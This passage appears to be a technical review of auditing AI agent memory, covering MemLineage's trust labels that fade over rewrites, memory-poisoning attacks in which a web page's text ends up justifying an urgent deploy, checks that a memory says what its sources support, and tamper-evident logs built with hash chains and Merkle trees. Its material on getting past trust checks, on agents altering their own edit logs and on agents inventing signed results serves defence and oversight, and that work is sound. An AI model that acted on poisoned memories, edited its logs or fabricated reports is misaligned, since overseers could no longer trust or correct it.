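| Merged note (the maximum) | | | 3, external | 0, trusted |

A higher threshold makes the system less cautious because it lets the agent use the merged note to justify an urgent deploy, even though the exception in that note came entirely from the web page. The lower threshold prevents this.

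### How the label disappears over several rewrites

Consolidation runs again and again, so a label may have to pass through many links. Ouyang and Hou tested a chain in which each rewrite has a lower weight than the one before. The weight of link number K is

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The label reaches the end only if every link is above the threshold. Because the weights keep falling, the last link decides the outcome.

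| Rewrites (K) | Weight of last link | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 2 | 0.63 | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 3 | 0.44 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 4 | 0.31 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | kept | lost | lost | lost |

With a threshold of 0.3, an entry still counts as untrusted after one rewrite, when its weight is three times the threshold. By the fifth rewrite, the weight is about 0.22 and the entry counts as trusted. The paper's grid covers one, two, three and five rewrites and matches these results. At a threshold of 0.9, the label is lost immediately because the weight must exceed the threshold, not just equal it. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five rewrites. By the formula, any threshold below 0.216 would work, but their grid had no value between 0.10 and 0.30.

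The steady decline is assumed rather than measured. Each link compares an entry with its immediate parent, and a fifth rewrite can be as close to the fourth as the first was to the original. But even without a decline, long chains are a problem because a single link below the threshold breaks them. If each link had an independent 90% chance of passing, the label would survive five rewrites 59% of the time and 30 nightly rewrites only 4% of the time. TierMem's inheritance suggests a remedy. If every merged entry kept direct pointers to its original sources, the system could look up their trust levels without following the chain.

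### When no source passes the threshold

If no parent has a weight above τ, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. The paper first calls this the conservative choice, since there is no evidence against the entry, but later acknowledges that it is the most permissive choice for the check on actions. An attacker who could keep the weights low would get past that check. The check could also fail by accident if a merge step dropped the list of parents, as IBM's dropped its support counts, because every merged entry would then become trusted.

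A second model that sets the weights can itself be manipulated, because it has to read the untrusted text. Ouyang and Hou give it each source as quoted data and tell it not to treat any of that data as a command. They also limit it to 20 sources of 2,000 characters each, but a consolidation run can easily read more than that.

One response is to treat an entry with no strong parent as untrusted. In the paper's strict mode, an entry with no parents can't justify a sensitive action. This rule blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the agent followed an instruction that had no parents because the user had saved it directly. The researchers constructed the tasks, so one in four isn't a real false-alarm rate, but the problem would affect every agent that acts on reminders. The paper's solution is to have the user confirm the action or to link the reminder to a trusted source.

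This stricter default wouldn't help with the merged note about urgent fixes. At τ = 0.5, Dana's note still passes the threshold, so the entry has a strong parent and counts as trusted. Catching that case requires a lower threshold, which strict mode also sets to zero for recorded links. All four harmless tasks still worked at zero, but the weights in the test were fixed in advance. A real second model may give irrelevant sources tiny positive scores, and a threshold of zero would then spread distrust through much of the store.

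Too much distrust can also block legitimate actions. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate actions with both trusted and untrusted material present. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever untrusted text was present allowed none of them. A finer rule specified which sources could set each detail, such as the recipient of a payment. Under this rule, 9 of the 13 actions were completed and all the untrusted values were kept out.

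### How MemLineage did against attacks

The main test was a scripted simulation of three types of attack. In the first, an unknown writer adds an entry to the store. In the second, a harmful entry arrives through a channel that the agent normally accepts, so it carries a valid signature. In the third, the agent itself turns untrusted text into a summary. With no defence, all three attacks worked. Signatures alone stopped only the first, because they prove who wrote an entry, not what it came from. MemLineage stopped all three. Removing the agent's memory also stopped all three, but the agent then failed all four harmless tasks.

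The script fixed the attacks, the agent's behaviour and the weights, so each result is either a success or a failure. Ouyang and Hou repeated the test 1,000 times with identical results, which shows that the software is consistent but adds no evidence about real attackers, who would adapt. MemLineage also used the easiest source of weights, counting every entry in context as 1. The paper doesn't test a real second model as the judge on this task, and it leaves the attention method to later work. The simulation therefore shows that the rule works when the links are right.

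Live trials give some support for MemLineage as a defence. In one session, an agent summarised an outside document into its memory, and in the next it recalled only the summary. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex carried out the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials (25%, 95% interval 11% to 47%). With MemLineage it did so in none (0% to 16%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. On gpt-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 2 of 10 trials (20%, 6% to 51%) to none (0% to 28%), but these trials are too few to show much. A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action, with or without a defence.

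MemLineage's own operations are fast compared with a typical call to a large model, which by the paper's estimate takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Saving an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72. Applying the trust rule to eight parents took about a thousandth of a millisecond. But these timings don't include estimating the weights. Counting everything in context as a source adds almost no time, but using a second model adds a call for every entry written. The large models that Liu and colleagues tested took more than 10 seconds per question.

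## Checking whether a memory says what its sources support

An overseer can use source links to find the passages to compare with an entry. The comparison can reveal unsupported content, which goes beyond what the sources establish, and lost content, which is useful information in the sources that the entry leaves out.

Omission and overstatement often occur together, because many of the words that consolidation drops limit a claim. If a user says "I'll probably move to Boston" and the memory reads "The user will move to Boston", the memory omits "probably" and so claims too much. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) looks at limits that only the verb form expresses, such as the difference between "is moving" and "moved".

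Unsupported content and lost content need separate checks. To find unsupported content, a checker takes each claim in the entry and looks for it in the history. To find lost content, it takes each fact in the history and looks for it in the entry.

### What must hold for an entry to be supported

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, split each entry into its "semantic obligations", the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold. One of their examples, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", has three.

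| Obligation | A passage that would support it | A passage that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The user moved to Boston | "I moved to Boston last week" | "I'd love to move to Boston" |
| The user has a new job | "I started the new job on Monday" | "I have an interview on Monday" |
| The job was the reason for the move | "I moved here for the job" | The two supporting passages above, taken together |

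The last obligation is the easiest to miss. The user might have moved to be near family and found the job afterwards, and both of the other claims would still be true. An entry counts as supported only if the history supports every obligation:

supported(entry) = 1 if every obligation has support, otherwise 0

Liu and Zhao's method labels an obligation as supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. The label depends on whether the obligation is clear enough to be true or false, whether any set of passages establishes it, and whether any set establishes the opposite. The method checks for support and contradiction separately, so missing evidence doesn't count as evidence against a claim. A later change doesn't count as a contradiction either, so the Boston entry remains supported after the user moves to Chicago.

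Relations are harder to list than facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a model seven kinds of relation to look for when it splits a sentence: who said something, cause, time, comparison, elaboration, negation and membership of a group.

Splitting a claim into parts helps little unless each part is checked against its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. The improvement was negligible when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. A checker should therefore search the history separately for the move, the job and the reason.

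### Reading beyond the citations

Liu and Zhao built an audit called DerivAudit based on these obligations and applied it to 400 unedited memory entries, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, a dataset for testing false memories.

The audit checked each entry twice, first against only the passages that the memory writer had cited, and then with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier history, with a limit of 16 in total. It excluded anything said after the agent wrote the entry, and it didn't accept older memories as independent evidence.

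| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of the insufficient ones that wider history rescued | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported with wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

About 187 of the 400 entries had too little support in their citations. For about 112 of those, the problem was the citations rather than the memory, but an overseer who read only the cited passages would have suspected all 187. Checking against the wider history still left 17% to 21% of entries unsupported.

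Checking an entry against more of the conversation history can also reveal an error that isn't visible in the cited passages. According to one entry, Tim "has been learning to play the violin for about four months". The cited passages seemed to support this. In the full conversation, Tim was learning the violin, but the four months referred to the piano.

Of the 201 entries with enough support in their citations, 39 depended on a combination of passages. A checker that requires a single passage to support the whole entry would reject all 39.

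In this study, two language model instances labeled every entry, and a third settled their disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96.0% of the labels. If a similar error rate held throughout, about 16 of the 391 entries with a clear label would be mislabeled. That many errors could matter for the 78 unsupported entries, though hardly for the 313 supported ones. The keyword search may also have missed evidence, although Liu and Zhao set aside cases where it reached its limit without finding support.

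### How many unsupported entries get through

Liu and Zhao then tested whether a language model could act as a verifier and decide which of the 391 entries to admit to memory. They used three open models and three kinds of check. In the first, the model was given the entry and its citations. In the second, it was given the entry and the wider history, and in the third it was also given a list of the entry's obligations.

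| Model | Check | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
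| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Seeing wider history clearly helped the models admit entries with incomplete citations. Gemma admitted 58.0% of them when it saw only the citations and 95.5% when it saw more. But every check admitted most of the unsupported entries, and Gemma and Llama admitted more of them with the wider history alone than with the citations.

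The Qwen figures show what this means for a memory store. With no check, the store would contain all 391 entries, and 78 of them (20%) would be unsupported. With the strictest check, it would contain:

- 313 × 0.907 ≈ 284 supported entries
- 78 × 0.769 ≈ 60 unsupported entries

The unsupported share would be 60 out of 344 entries, or about 17%. Reducing it from 20% would remove 29 supported entries along with 18 unsupported ones. The gain from checking obligations is also uncertain. Qwen let in 66 unsupported entries with citations alone, and the drop to 60 could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

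This result depends partly on the threshold. Liu and Zhao set Qwen's threshold to reject at most about a tenth of the supported entries in the tuning data. A stricter setting would block more errors but also more valid memories. The strictest check does better with Gemma, admitting about 294 supported and 46 unsupported entries, which lowers the unsupported share to 14%. All three models are fairly small open models, and current frontier models may do better.

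### Why several true facts can make a false entry convincing

One of the unsupported entries concerns a user called Sharon Brown. In the history, she hopes to set up a sports academy, and she has a supportive group of friends and contacts. The memory entry combines these details to say that the project is already under way and that her friends are supporting it, neither of which the history establishes.

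Liu and Zhao tested such cases with 70 sets of matched examples. Each set had a valid and an invalid memory, with the evidence either close together or spread over several passages. In the invalid cases with spread-out evidence, the passages supported each fact but not the relation between the facts. Qwen detected only 8.6% of these when it judged the memory as a whole and 11.4% when it was given the obligations.

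Valid memories often combine facts from several sessions, so a verifier has to accept such combinations. But a collection of relevant, true facts also makes an invented relation between them look well supported. This problem has been called the distributed-evidence paradox.

A control test ruled out the length of the evidence as the cause. The researchers replaced the relevant facts with unrelated conversation of the same length in the same positions. Qwen's acceptance of the invalid entries fell from 88.4% to 10.1% when it judged them whole, and to zero when it had the obligations. It also rejected most valid entries once the researchers removed the evidence for them, so its judgments depended on the passages. Relevant but insufficient facts may also be why wider history made Gemma and Llama admit more unsupported entries, since a search for related passages tends to find such facts.

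Checking each fact separately lets more unsupported relations through unless someone also checks the relations between facts. On another set of 512 examples, Qwen detected 60.8% of unsupported relations when it judged whole entries and 16.5% when it judged isolated claims. Gemma's detection rate fell from 93.7% to zero. No format worked best in every case. A compact list of claims and relations worked well with Qwen, but it made Gemma reject all 39 of the valid memories that needed several passages to support them. An overseer should therefore retest a checking prompt whenever the underlying model changes.

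Longer lists of obligations caused a different problem. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and, without changing them, asked the verifier to check two or four additional facts, all known to be true.

| Model | Accepted with no additions | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | Not tested | 35.5% |

Liu and Zhao call this accumulated verification noise. Each addition is another detail the verifier may fail to confirm, and one failure is enough for it to reject the whole entry. Qwen's confidence also fell for nearly every entry, but rarely far enough to change its decision.

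Gemma's drop is too large to be explained by independent doubts about each fact. If each of three checks had a 93.3% chance of passing, all three would pass 81% of the time, not 12%. The added facts came from other entries in the same conversation, but the evidence shown to the verifier stayed the same, which likely contributed to the drop. That evidence may not have covered the additions, and if it didn't, a verifier had good reason to reject them. Either way, it is safer to check only what the entry asserts and to supply evidence for each part.

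Repeated consolidation gives these errors more chances to enter. Liu and Zhao followed entries through several rounds of rewriting and looked for changes in when something happened, or in whether it was planned, uncertain or complete. With Gemma as the writer, 8.4% of entries had a timing error when first written and 69.7% had one by the fourth round. Errors about whether something had really happened rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The entries and settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. An overseer should still compare each new version with the original transcripts, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss any error already there.

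### Finding what a merge left out

Lost content is harder for a model to notice because it leaves no wrong sentence to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work for an AI evaluation company, measured this difference on notes that AI systems draft from medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then counted how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance would be 50%.

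Across eight versions of the test, models ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. When models were shown a single note, they did not flag notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes in any version. Rewording the prompt and taking several votes made little difference.

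The remedy that helped was to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One prompt that did this found 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A slower pipeline that checked each fact separately found 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both methods were big improvements but still missed well over half of the omissions. Medical notes are longer and more repetitive than most memory entries, so these rates may not carry over to agent memory.

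*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness in a more general test, but models did much better when a marker showed where text was missing. An overseer with saved versions can get such markers from a diff. The checker can then look for each removed name, date or condition in the current store.

*MEMOIR* uses checks of this kind before it accepts a merge. A large model writes the merged entry, and a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, compares it with the originals under three prompts:

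- A strict test asks whether every fact, name, number, date and relation can still be recovered.
- A checklist test has the model go through each original entry item by item.
- A search for a lost fact tells the model to assume that something is missing and to try hard to find it.

Each prompt produces a one-word verdict, lossless or lossy, and an unclear answer counts as lossy. The system accepts the merge if at least two of the three verdicts are lossless, the new text is at most 90% as long as the originals, and at least 45% of the originals' content words appear in it. Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "while". If one of the originals has often helped the agent answer questions, all three verdicts must be lossless.

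Merging Dana's and Lee's notes into "Lee approves deploys" would fail the word test because only 3 of the 10 content words survive. But a version that dropped only the end date would keep 70% of them and pass. The word test therefore catches drastic cuts, but detecting the loss of a single date depends on the model's verdicts.

The researchers compared 100 merges that had passed these tests with 100 that had gone through without them. They used a different small model, Mistral-7B, to check the merges for lost information.

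| Result | Merges without checks | Merges with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merges with a lost fact, according to the auditing model | 18 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Test questions the memory could no longer answer | 24 of 1,120 | 3 of 1,120 |
| Reduction in the size of the active store | 1.55% | 1.42% |

The checks removed most of the damage. The auditing model found no losses in 100 checked merges, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.95% (with 95% confidence), or about 30 bad merges in every 1,000. Three questions also became unanswerable, so either the model missed something or the merged text was harder to find. Small models are probably poor at spotting omissions, as Fox and colleagues' results suggest, but this one found 18 in the unchecked merges.

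In a pilot with two stores, the system accepted four merges when two of the three verdicts had to be favorable, and none when all three did. Each of the four had therefore been rated lossy under at least one prompt.

The checks also allow few merges, so the active store shrank by only 1.42%. The full archive didn't shrink at all because the system keeps the originals. A more aggressive version that also deleted entries achieved a 7.15% reduction, but the auditor found losses in 385 of that version's 615 operations.

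### Testing whether facts can be recovered

An overseer can also test a whole store by checking how many known facts survive in it. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced sampled facts from conversations into the memories that different systems had built. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the facts intact and Memory-R2 kept 72.6%. A surviving fact could become harder to retrieve if the system had reworded it, split it across entries or surrounded it with unrelated text.

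*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a benchmark. It has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about skills, knowledge, past events, personality and preferences, or 1,550 in total. Every fact had a matching task that gave the user a natural chance to reveal it without naming it. For example, a request for help with paying off a loan could show how cautious the user was with money.

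After all the tasks, one model tried to work out each fact from the memory alone, and a second model graded its answer from 0 to 1. The first model saw either the whole store or only the five entries that the system's own search returned.

| Memory system | Score with the whole store | Score with five entries |
|---|---|---|
| Every message kept word for word | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem0 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
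| A-Mem | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem-T | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Mem-T scored low because its memory store was too large for the reading model's context window. Measuring task success would not have shown any of these differences, since agents completed over 99.8% of the tasks even with no memory.

The system in the top row discarded nothing, yet the model still scored only 0.624, so consolidation can't explain most of the shortfall in the other whole-store scores. Some facts never came up clearly in conversation, and others were hard to infer from what the user said. Mem0 and A-Mem scored within about 0.01 of the complete record, so by this measure they lost very little. Scores fell more when the model could see only five entries, and in that condition A-Mem's notes did better than the raw messages.

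Past events were the hardest to recover. With the whole store, the three systems whose stores fit in the context window scored 0.42 to 0.45 on past events and 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences. Ma and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is often in linking an event to its effect on the user, a relation like the one in the Boston example.

When a fact couldn't be recovered, another model checked the conversation to see whether the user had ever disclosed it, since a memory system isn't the cause of the failure if it never received the fact. The model's judgements matched human ones in 71 of 86 cases. But when people reviewed 30 failures that the model had attributed to memory, they confirmed in only 22 that the user had disclosed the fact.

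No list of facts to check exists for real users, so an overseer can plant known facts in a test account or list facts from a sample of transcripts. The overseer can then score answers to the same questions, first using the raw transcripts and then using the consolidated store. The difference between the two scores is a fair estimate of what consolidation lost.

### What an automatic check can settle

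Software can settle questions that have an exact answer, such as whether a quotation appears in its source or a merged entry still contains a required date. *MemTxn* (2026) used a fixed rule to decide whether a source supported a proposed value. The rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 that researchers had corrupted by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting content from outside the source. The best alternative wrongly accepted 49 of the corrupted values. The errors were artificial and came from only 12 test items, and they all changed the wording in ways that a strict comparison can detect. The invented support for Sharon Brown's academy is a different kind of error, because the facts behind it are real.

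A model's verdict on meaning is useful only for flagging entries for a person to review. Of the 47 entries that Qwen rejected under its strictest check, 18 (38%) were unsupported, nearly twice the share in the whole set. For Gemma the figure was 32 of 51 (63%). Reviewing only rejected entries would therefore find errors faster than reading at random. But the models had accepted most of the unsupported entries, so the overseer also needs to sample from the accepted ones. Automatically deleting rejected entries would be a mistake, because many of them are supported.

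Even a perfect check of a memory against its sources can't catch an error in the sources themselves. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested a published safeguard, A-MemGuard, on false claims that came with supporting text. The safeguard rejected at most 1% of these claims with three of the four model families, and 18% with the fourth. With one family, it withheld a third of the true claims while letting every false one through. If a user gives the wrong date or a web page is mistaken, only evidence from outside the agent's history can reveal the error.

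## Protecting the record from alteration while allowing erasure

An overseer can rely on saved versions, source links and transcripts only if nobody has changed them after they were recorded. The agent, an outsider or the company operating the system might change them, and each requires a different defence.

An agent can alter the log of its memory edits, even without bad intent, if its tools can write to where the log is stored. For example, a model told to clear out old files while consolidating memory could delete last year's log along with last year's notes. The defence is to deny the agent write access to the log. Ordinary software carries out the agent's memory edits and records each one under an account the agent can't use, so the agent still decides what to remember but can't change the log.

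Digital signatures are the main defence against outsiders. The logging software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't forge a record or change a signed one. But the intruder could delete signed records or restore an old signed version of the whole store, and every remaining signature would still be valid. Someone who takes over the machine that holds the key can sign anything, so the key should be kept on a separate machine.

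The operator has the keys, the database and the backups, so neither access limits nor signatures constrain it. If a bad merge led an agent to cause a loss, the operator might want to alter the log to make that merge look more careful. Only a copy of the original log, or a fingerprint of it, held by someone else can expose the change. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this case and treats the keeper of the log as completely untrusted. Its design aims to detect tampering because nobody can stop a keeper from altering data it holds.

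### Hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function for logs, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the text gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers a new record together with the hash before it:

C_i = H(C_(i−1) ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose record 1042 describes the merge of Dana's and Lee's notes into "Lee approves deploys". After a complaint, someone edits the record so that the merged note includes the end date of 14 June. This changes hash 1042 and every hash after it. An overseer can detect the edit by recomputing the chain, but only if they saved a hash from 1042 onwards before the edit, because the editor can recompute the chain too.

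Each Git commit includes the hash of the commit before it, which links the commits in a chain. An agent with full control of a repository can still rewrite its history and produce a new, consistent chain. A team that uses Git as its audit trail should therefore save the hash of the latest commit somewhere the agent can't reach.

Proving one record's place in a chain requires data about every later record. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the average proof at 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. This hardly matters for a single memory store. At 1,000 changes a night, a store gathers 365,000 records in a year, and an average proof would take about 6 megabytes. A plain chain is enough for a team that reads its own log in full, but it suits a large platform badly because each customer wants to check a few records and shouldn't see anyone else's.

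### Merkle tree logs

A Merkle tree makes these proofs much shorter by hashing records in pairs. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies a public log that uses such a tree to record the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (IETF, 2021) has replaced it, but the older text contains a clear worked example of the tree.

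Take four records from the release assistant's log:

- R1: the agent creates Dana's note, m1
- R2: the agent creates Lee's note, m2
- R3: run-7 merges m1 and m2 into m3
- R4: run-7 ends

The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left.

```
                 ABCD = hash(AB, CD)
                /                   \
       AB = hash(A, B)         CD = hash(C, D)
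        /         \             /         \
  A = hash(R1) B = hash(R2) C = hash(R3) D = hash(R4)
```

The top hash, ABCD, is called the root and depends on every record below it. The full specification also puts a byte of value 0 in front of each record and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

An auditor who has saved the root can now check that the merge is in the log. The log's software sends R3 with two hashes, D and AB, which together form an inclusion proof. The auditor then does three calculations:

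1. Hash R3 to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD and compare the result with the saved root.

If R3 differs from the original by a single character, the last step won't match. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof in a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proofs in Crosby and Wallach's prototype took about 3,100 bytes for a log of 80 million events, partly because the prototype stored searchable labels beside each hash.

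### How a consistency proof exposes rewritten history

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log under a particular root, but not that today's log still contains everything last month's did. To check this, the auditor asks for a consistency proof between the old root and the new one.

Suppose the log has grown from four records to seven. The new root combines the old one with a hash of the three new records:

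new root = hash(ABCD, EFG)

The auditor needs only one extra hash, EFG, which the log's software sends. The auditor hashes it with the saved ABCD and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four records are unchanged.

Suppose the operator has secretly rewritten R3. Its hash is different, so the left half of the tree no longer produces ABCD, and the new root covers the altered half. To satisfy the auditor, the operator would need a value that gives the new root when hashed with the original ABCD, and finding one would mean breaking the hash function. The check fails, so the auditor knows that at least one of the first four records has changed, but would need a saved copy of the log to find out which.

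Going from four records to seven is an easy case because the old tree is one complete half of the new tree. If the old log had held three records, the proof would need four hashes: AB and C to rebuild the old root, plus D and EFG to compute the new one. A proof for a log of a million records needs at most 21 hashes.

Speed isn't an obstacle either. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged and signed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and signing took over 80% of that time. At that rate, logging a consolidation run with 1,000 changes would take less than a second.

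### Why someone else has to hold the root

Logs usually publish their roots in signed checkpoints. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a log for the actions of AI agents. Each agent signs its own events, and each checkpoint contains the number of records, the root, the time, a counter and the log's ID. A separate server supplies the proofs.

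Checkpoints offer little protection if only the operator has them. The operator could rewrite a record, rebuild the tree and sign new checkpoints with the old dates. Every proof checked against the new checkpoints would succeed. A customer who had received the original root would notice, because no valid proof could connect that root to the new tree.

The operator could also keep two versions of the log, each consistent over time, and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues deal with this by having auditors exchange the roots they receive. Two conflicting roots signed by the log prove misbehaviour, and the operator can't disown its signature. Crosby and Wallach mention the simpler method of printing the root in a newspaper so that everyone sees the same one. For a memory store, an automatic email to the customer and an outside auditor would serve much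 the same purpose, provided the two sometimes compare what they received.

Records written since the last published checkpoint have no such protection. If run-7 ends at 02:16 and the next root is published at noon, the operator has almost ten hours to rewrite its records. It is better to publish a root at the end of every run, before any agent loads the new memory.

Someone also has to check the roots, because an operator that knows nobody will ever check a certain checkpoint can alter the records it covers without risk. Auditors don't have to check everything, though. Crosby and Wallach point out that random checks are very likely to catch an operator that tampers regularly.

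### Deleting from a log that only grows

When an agent deletes a memory, the log records the entry's ID, the run or person responsible, the time and the reason. This record, called a tombstone, lets an auditor distinguish an authorised deletion from a fault or an attack.

The old text may still be in earlier log records, and sometimes it must be erased from those too. Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" replaces erased records with a stub that holds only a hash. In the four-record tree, a team could erase R1 and R2 and keep the hash AB. The root would stay the same, and anyone could still prove that R3 and R4 belong to the log.

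An operator could abuse this to delete awkward records, so under safe deletion the software also marks each record that the operator must keep. A pair is marked if either of its members is, and so on up to the root, and the hashes cover the marks. Suppose the software marks every merge. An auditor who asks for R1 and receives AB without a mark knows that neither missing record was a merge. If the operator deleted R3 and returned CD instead, the mark on CD would show that a required record was missing, as long as the software had marked R3 correctly.

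In a test with four million events, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98.1% of the events, which let them remove 95.1% of the tree's hashes and labels. The team must choose the types of marks when it creates the log. Before erasing a stretch of events, it must also finish any audit that uses a checkpoint from within that stretch, because the software can't produce the proofs for it afterwards.

### Changes that leave the text alone

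A log of text edits can miss changes that strongly affect an agent. Many memory systems rank entries and show the agent only the top few, so a change in ranking can hide a note as effectively as deletion would.

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, an August paper by an independent researcher, brings such changes into the audit trail. Each memory has a weight between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how often searches return it. When using a memory leads to a good or bad outcome, the system updates the weight:

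j = tanh(good outcomes − bad outcomes)

new weight = old weight × e^(0.2 × j), kept between 0.1 and 3.0

The tanh function turns the running total into a number between −1 and 1, so no single update can lower the weight by more than about 18% or raise it by more than about 22%. But repeated updates add up, and a memory whose weight starts at 1 reaches the minimum of 0.1 after 12 bad outcomes in a row. If that happened to the note with Lee's end date, the agent might hardly ever see it again, although a comparison of the store's text would show no difference.

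For each change to a memory's weight, MutMem signs a record containing the company, the memory, the old and new weights, and a link to the event behind the change. Each record also links to the previous one for the same memory. In tests, the database rejected direct edits, signatures copied from another memory or company, and attempts to start a second history for one memory. Saidi then altered the stored data in four ways, including changing a live weight, and the verification software detected all four. Over 20 measured changes on one machine, each change took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and an average of 966 bytes of storage.

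Another of Saidi's experiments shows how much this kind of data can affect an agent's answers. For each of 100 questions, the system's memory included five planted passages that supported a false answer. The system had labelled these passages as likely poison without altering their text. When its search ignored the labels, planted passages reached the top five results for 94 of the questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. When the search used the labels, no planted passages reached the top five, and accuracy was 65%. Saidi had tuned the detector on the same questions, so the test doesn't measure how well it would spot a new attack. But the planted text was identical in both conditions, so the labels alone made the difference. An attacker who could change them unnoticed could keep true memories out of the results in the same way. An audit trail should therefore cover weights, labels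 and any other setting that determines what the agent sees.

### What a log can't prove

A valid log proves what the system recorded, but not that the record was true, complete or wise. All 500 false passages planted in Saidi's test had valid provenance because the system had correctly recorded their arrival. This is consistent with MemLineage, where signatures alone stopped only one of three attacks.

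The limit also applies to agents' reports of their own work. Malkapuram and colleagues expect their log to guarantee that agents can't "fabricate or modify evidence without detection". The guarantee holds for later modification, but if an agent invented the result of a security scan and signed it at once, the entry would pass every check of the log. So would a merge record in which the consolidating model listed the wrong sources.

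Missing records are harder to detect than altered ones, since a change that never reached the log leaves nothing to verify. Certificate Transparency partly addresses this by immediately giving anyone who submits a certificate a signed receipt. If the certificate doesn't appear in the log within a set time, the receipt proves that the log failed to include it. A memory service could issue a similar receipt for each write, which would expose records lost after submission. Finding an edit that bypassed the service would still require a comparison with a snapshot.

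The merge that dropped 14 June would have a perfect inclusion proof even though it was unwise. Laurie and colleagues say their logs don't detect wrongly issued certificates either, and rely on website owners to look for them. Stolen keys are another gap. Saidi notes that a thief with the signing key could authorise harmful changes until someone noticed the theft and revoked the key.

### Laws that require logs and laws that require erasure

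Memory stores often contain personal data. The notes about Dana and Lee identify two employees and reveal when one of them is on leave. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. This right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must process to comply with another EU or national law.

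The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Companies that provide these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

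These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by EU product safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
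| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

None of the three articles mentions agent memory, so applying them to memory edits is a matter of interpretation. They arguably apply because consolidation can change how a system behaves. If a recruitment agent rewrote its notes on what makes a good candidate, investigators would probably need a record of the change to identify the risk. But Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a provider might argue that logging the time of each run is enough. The release assistant probably isn't high-risk, in which case the logging duties wouldn't apply to it, though GDPR would still apply to its notes.

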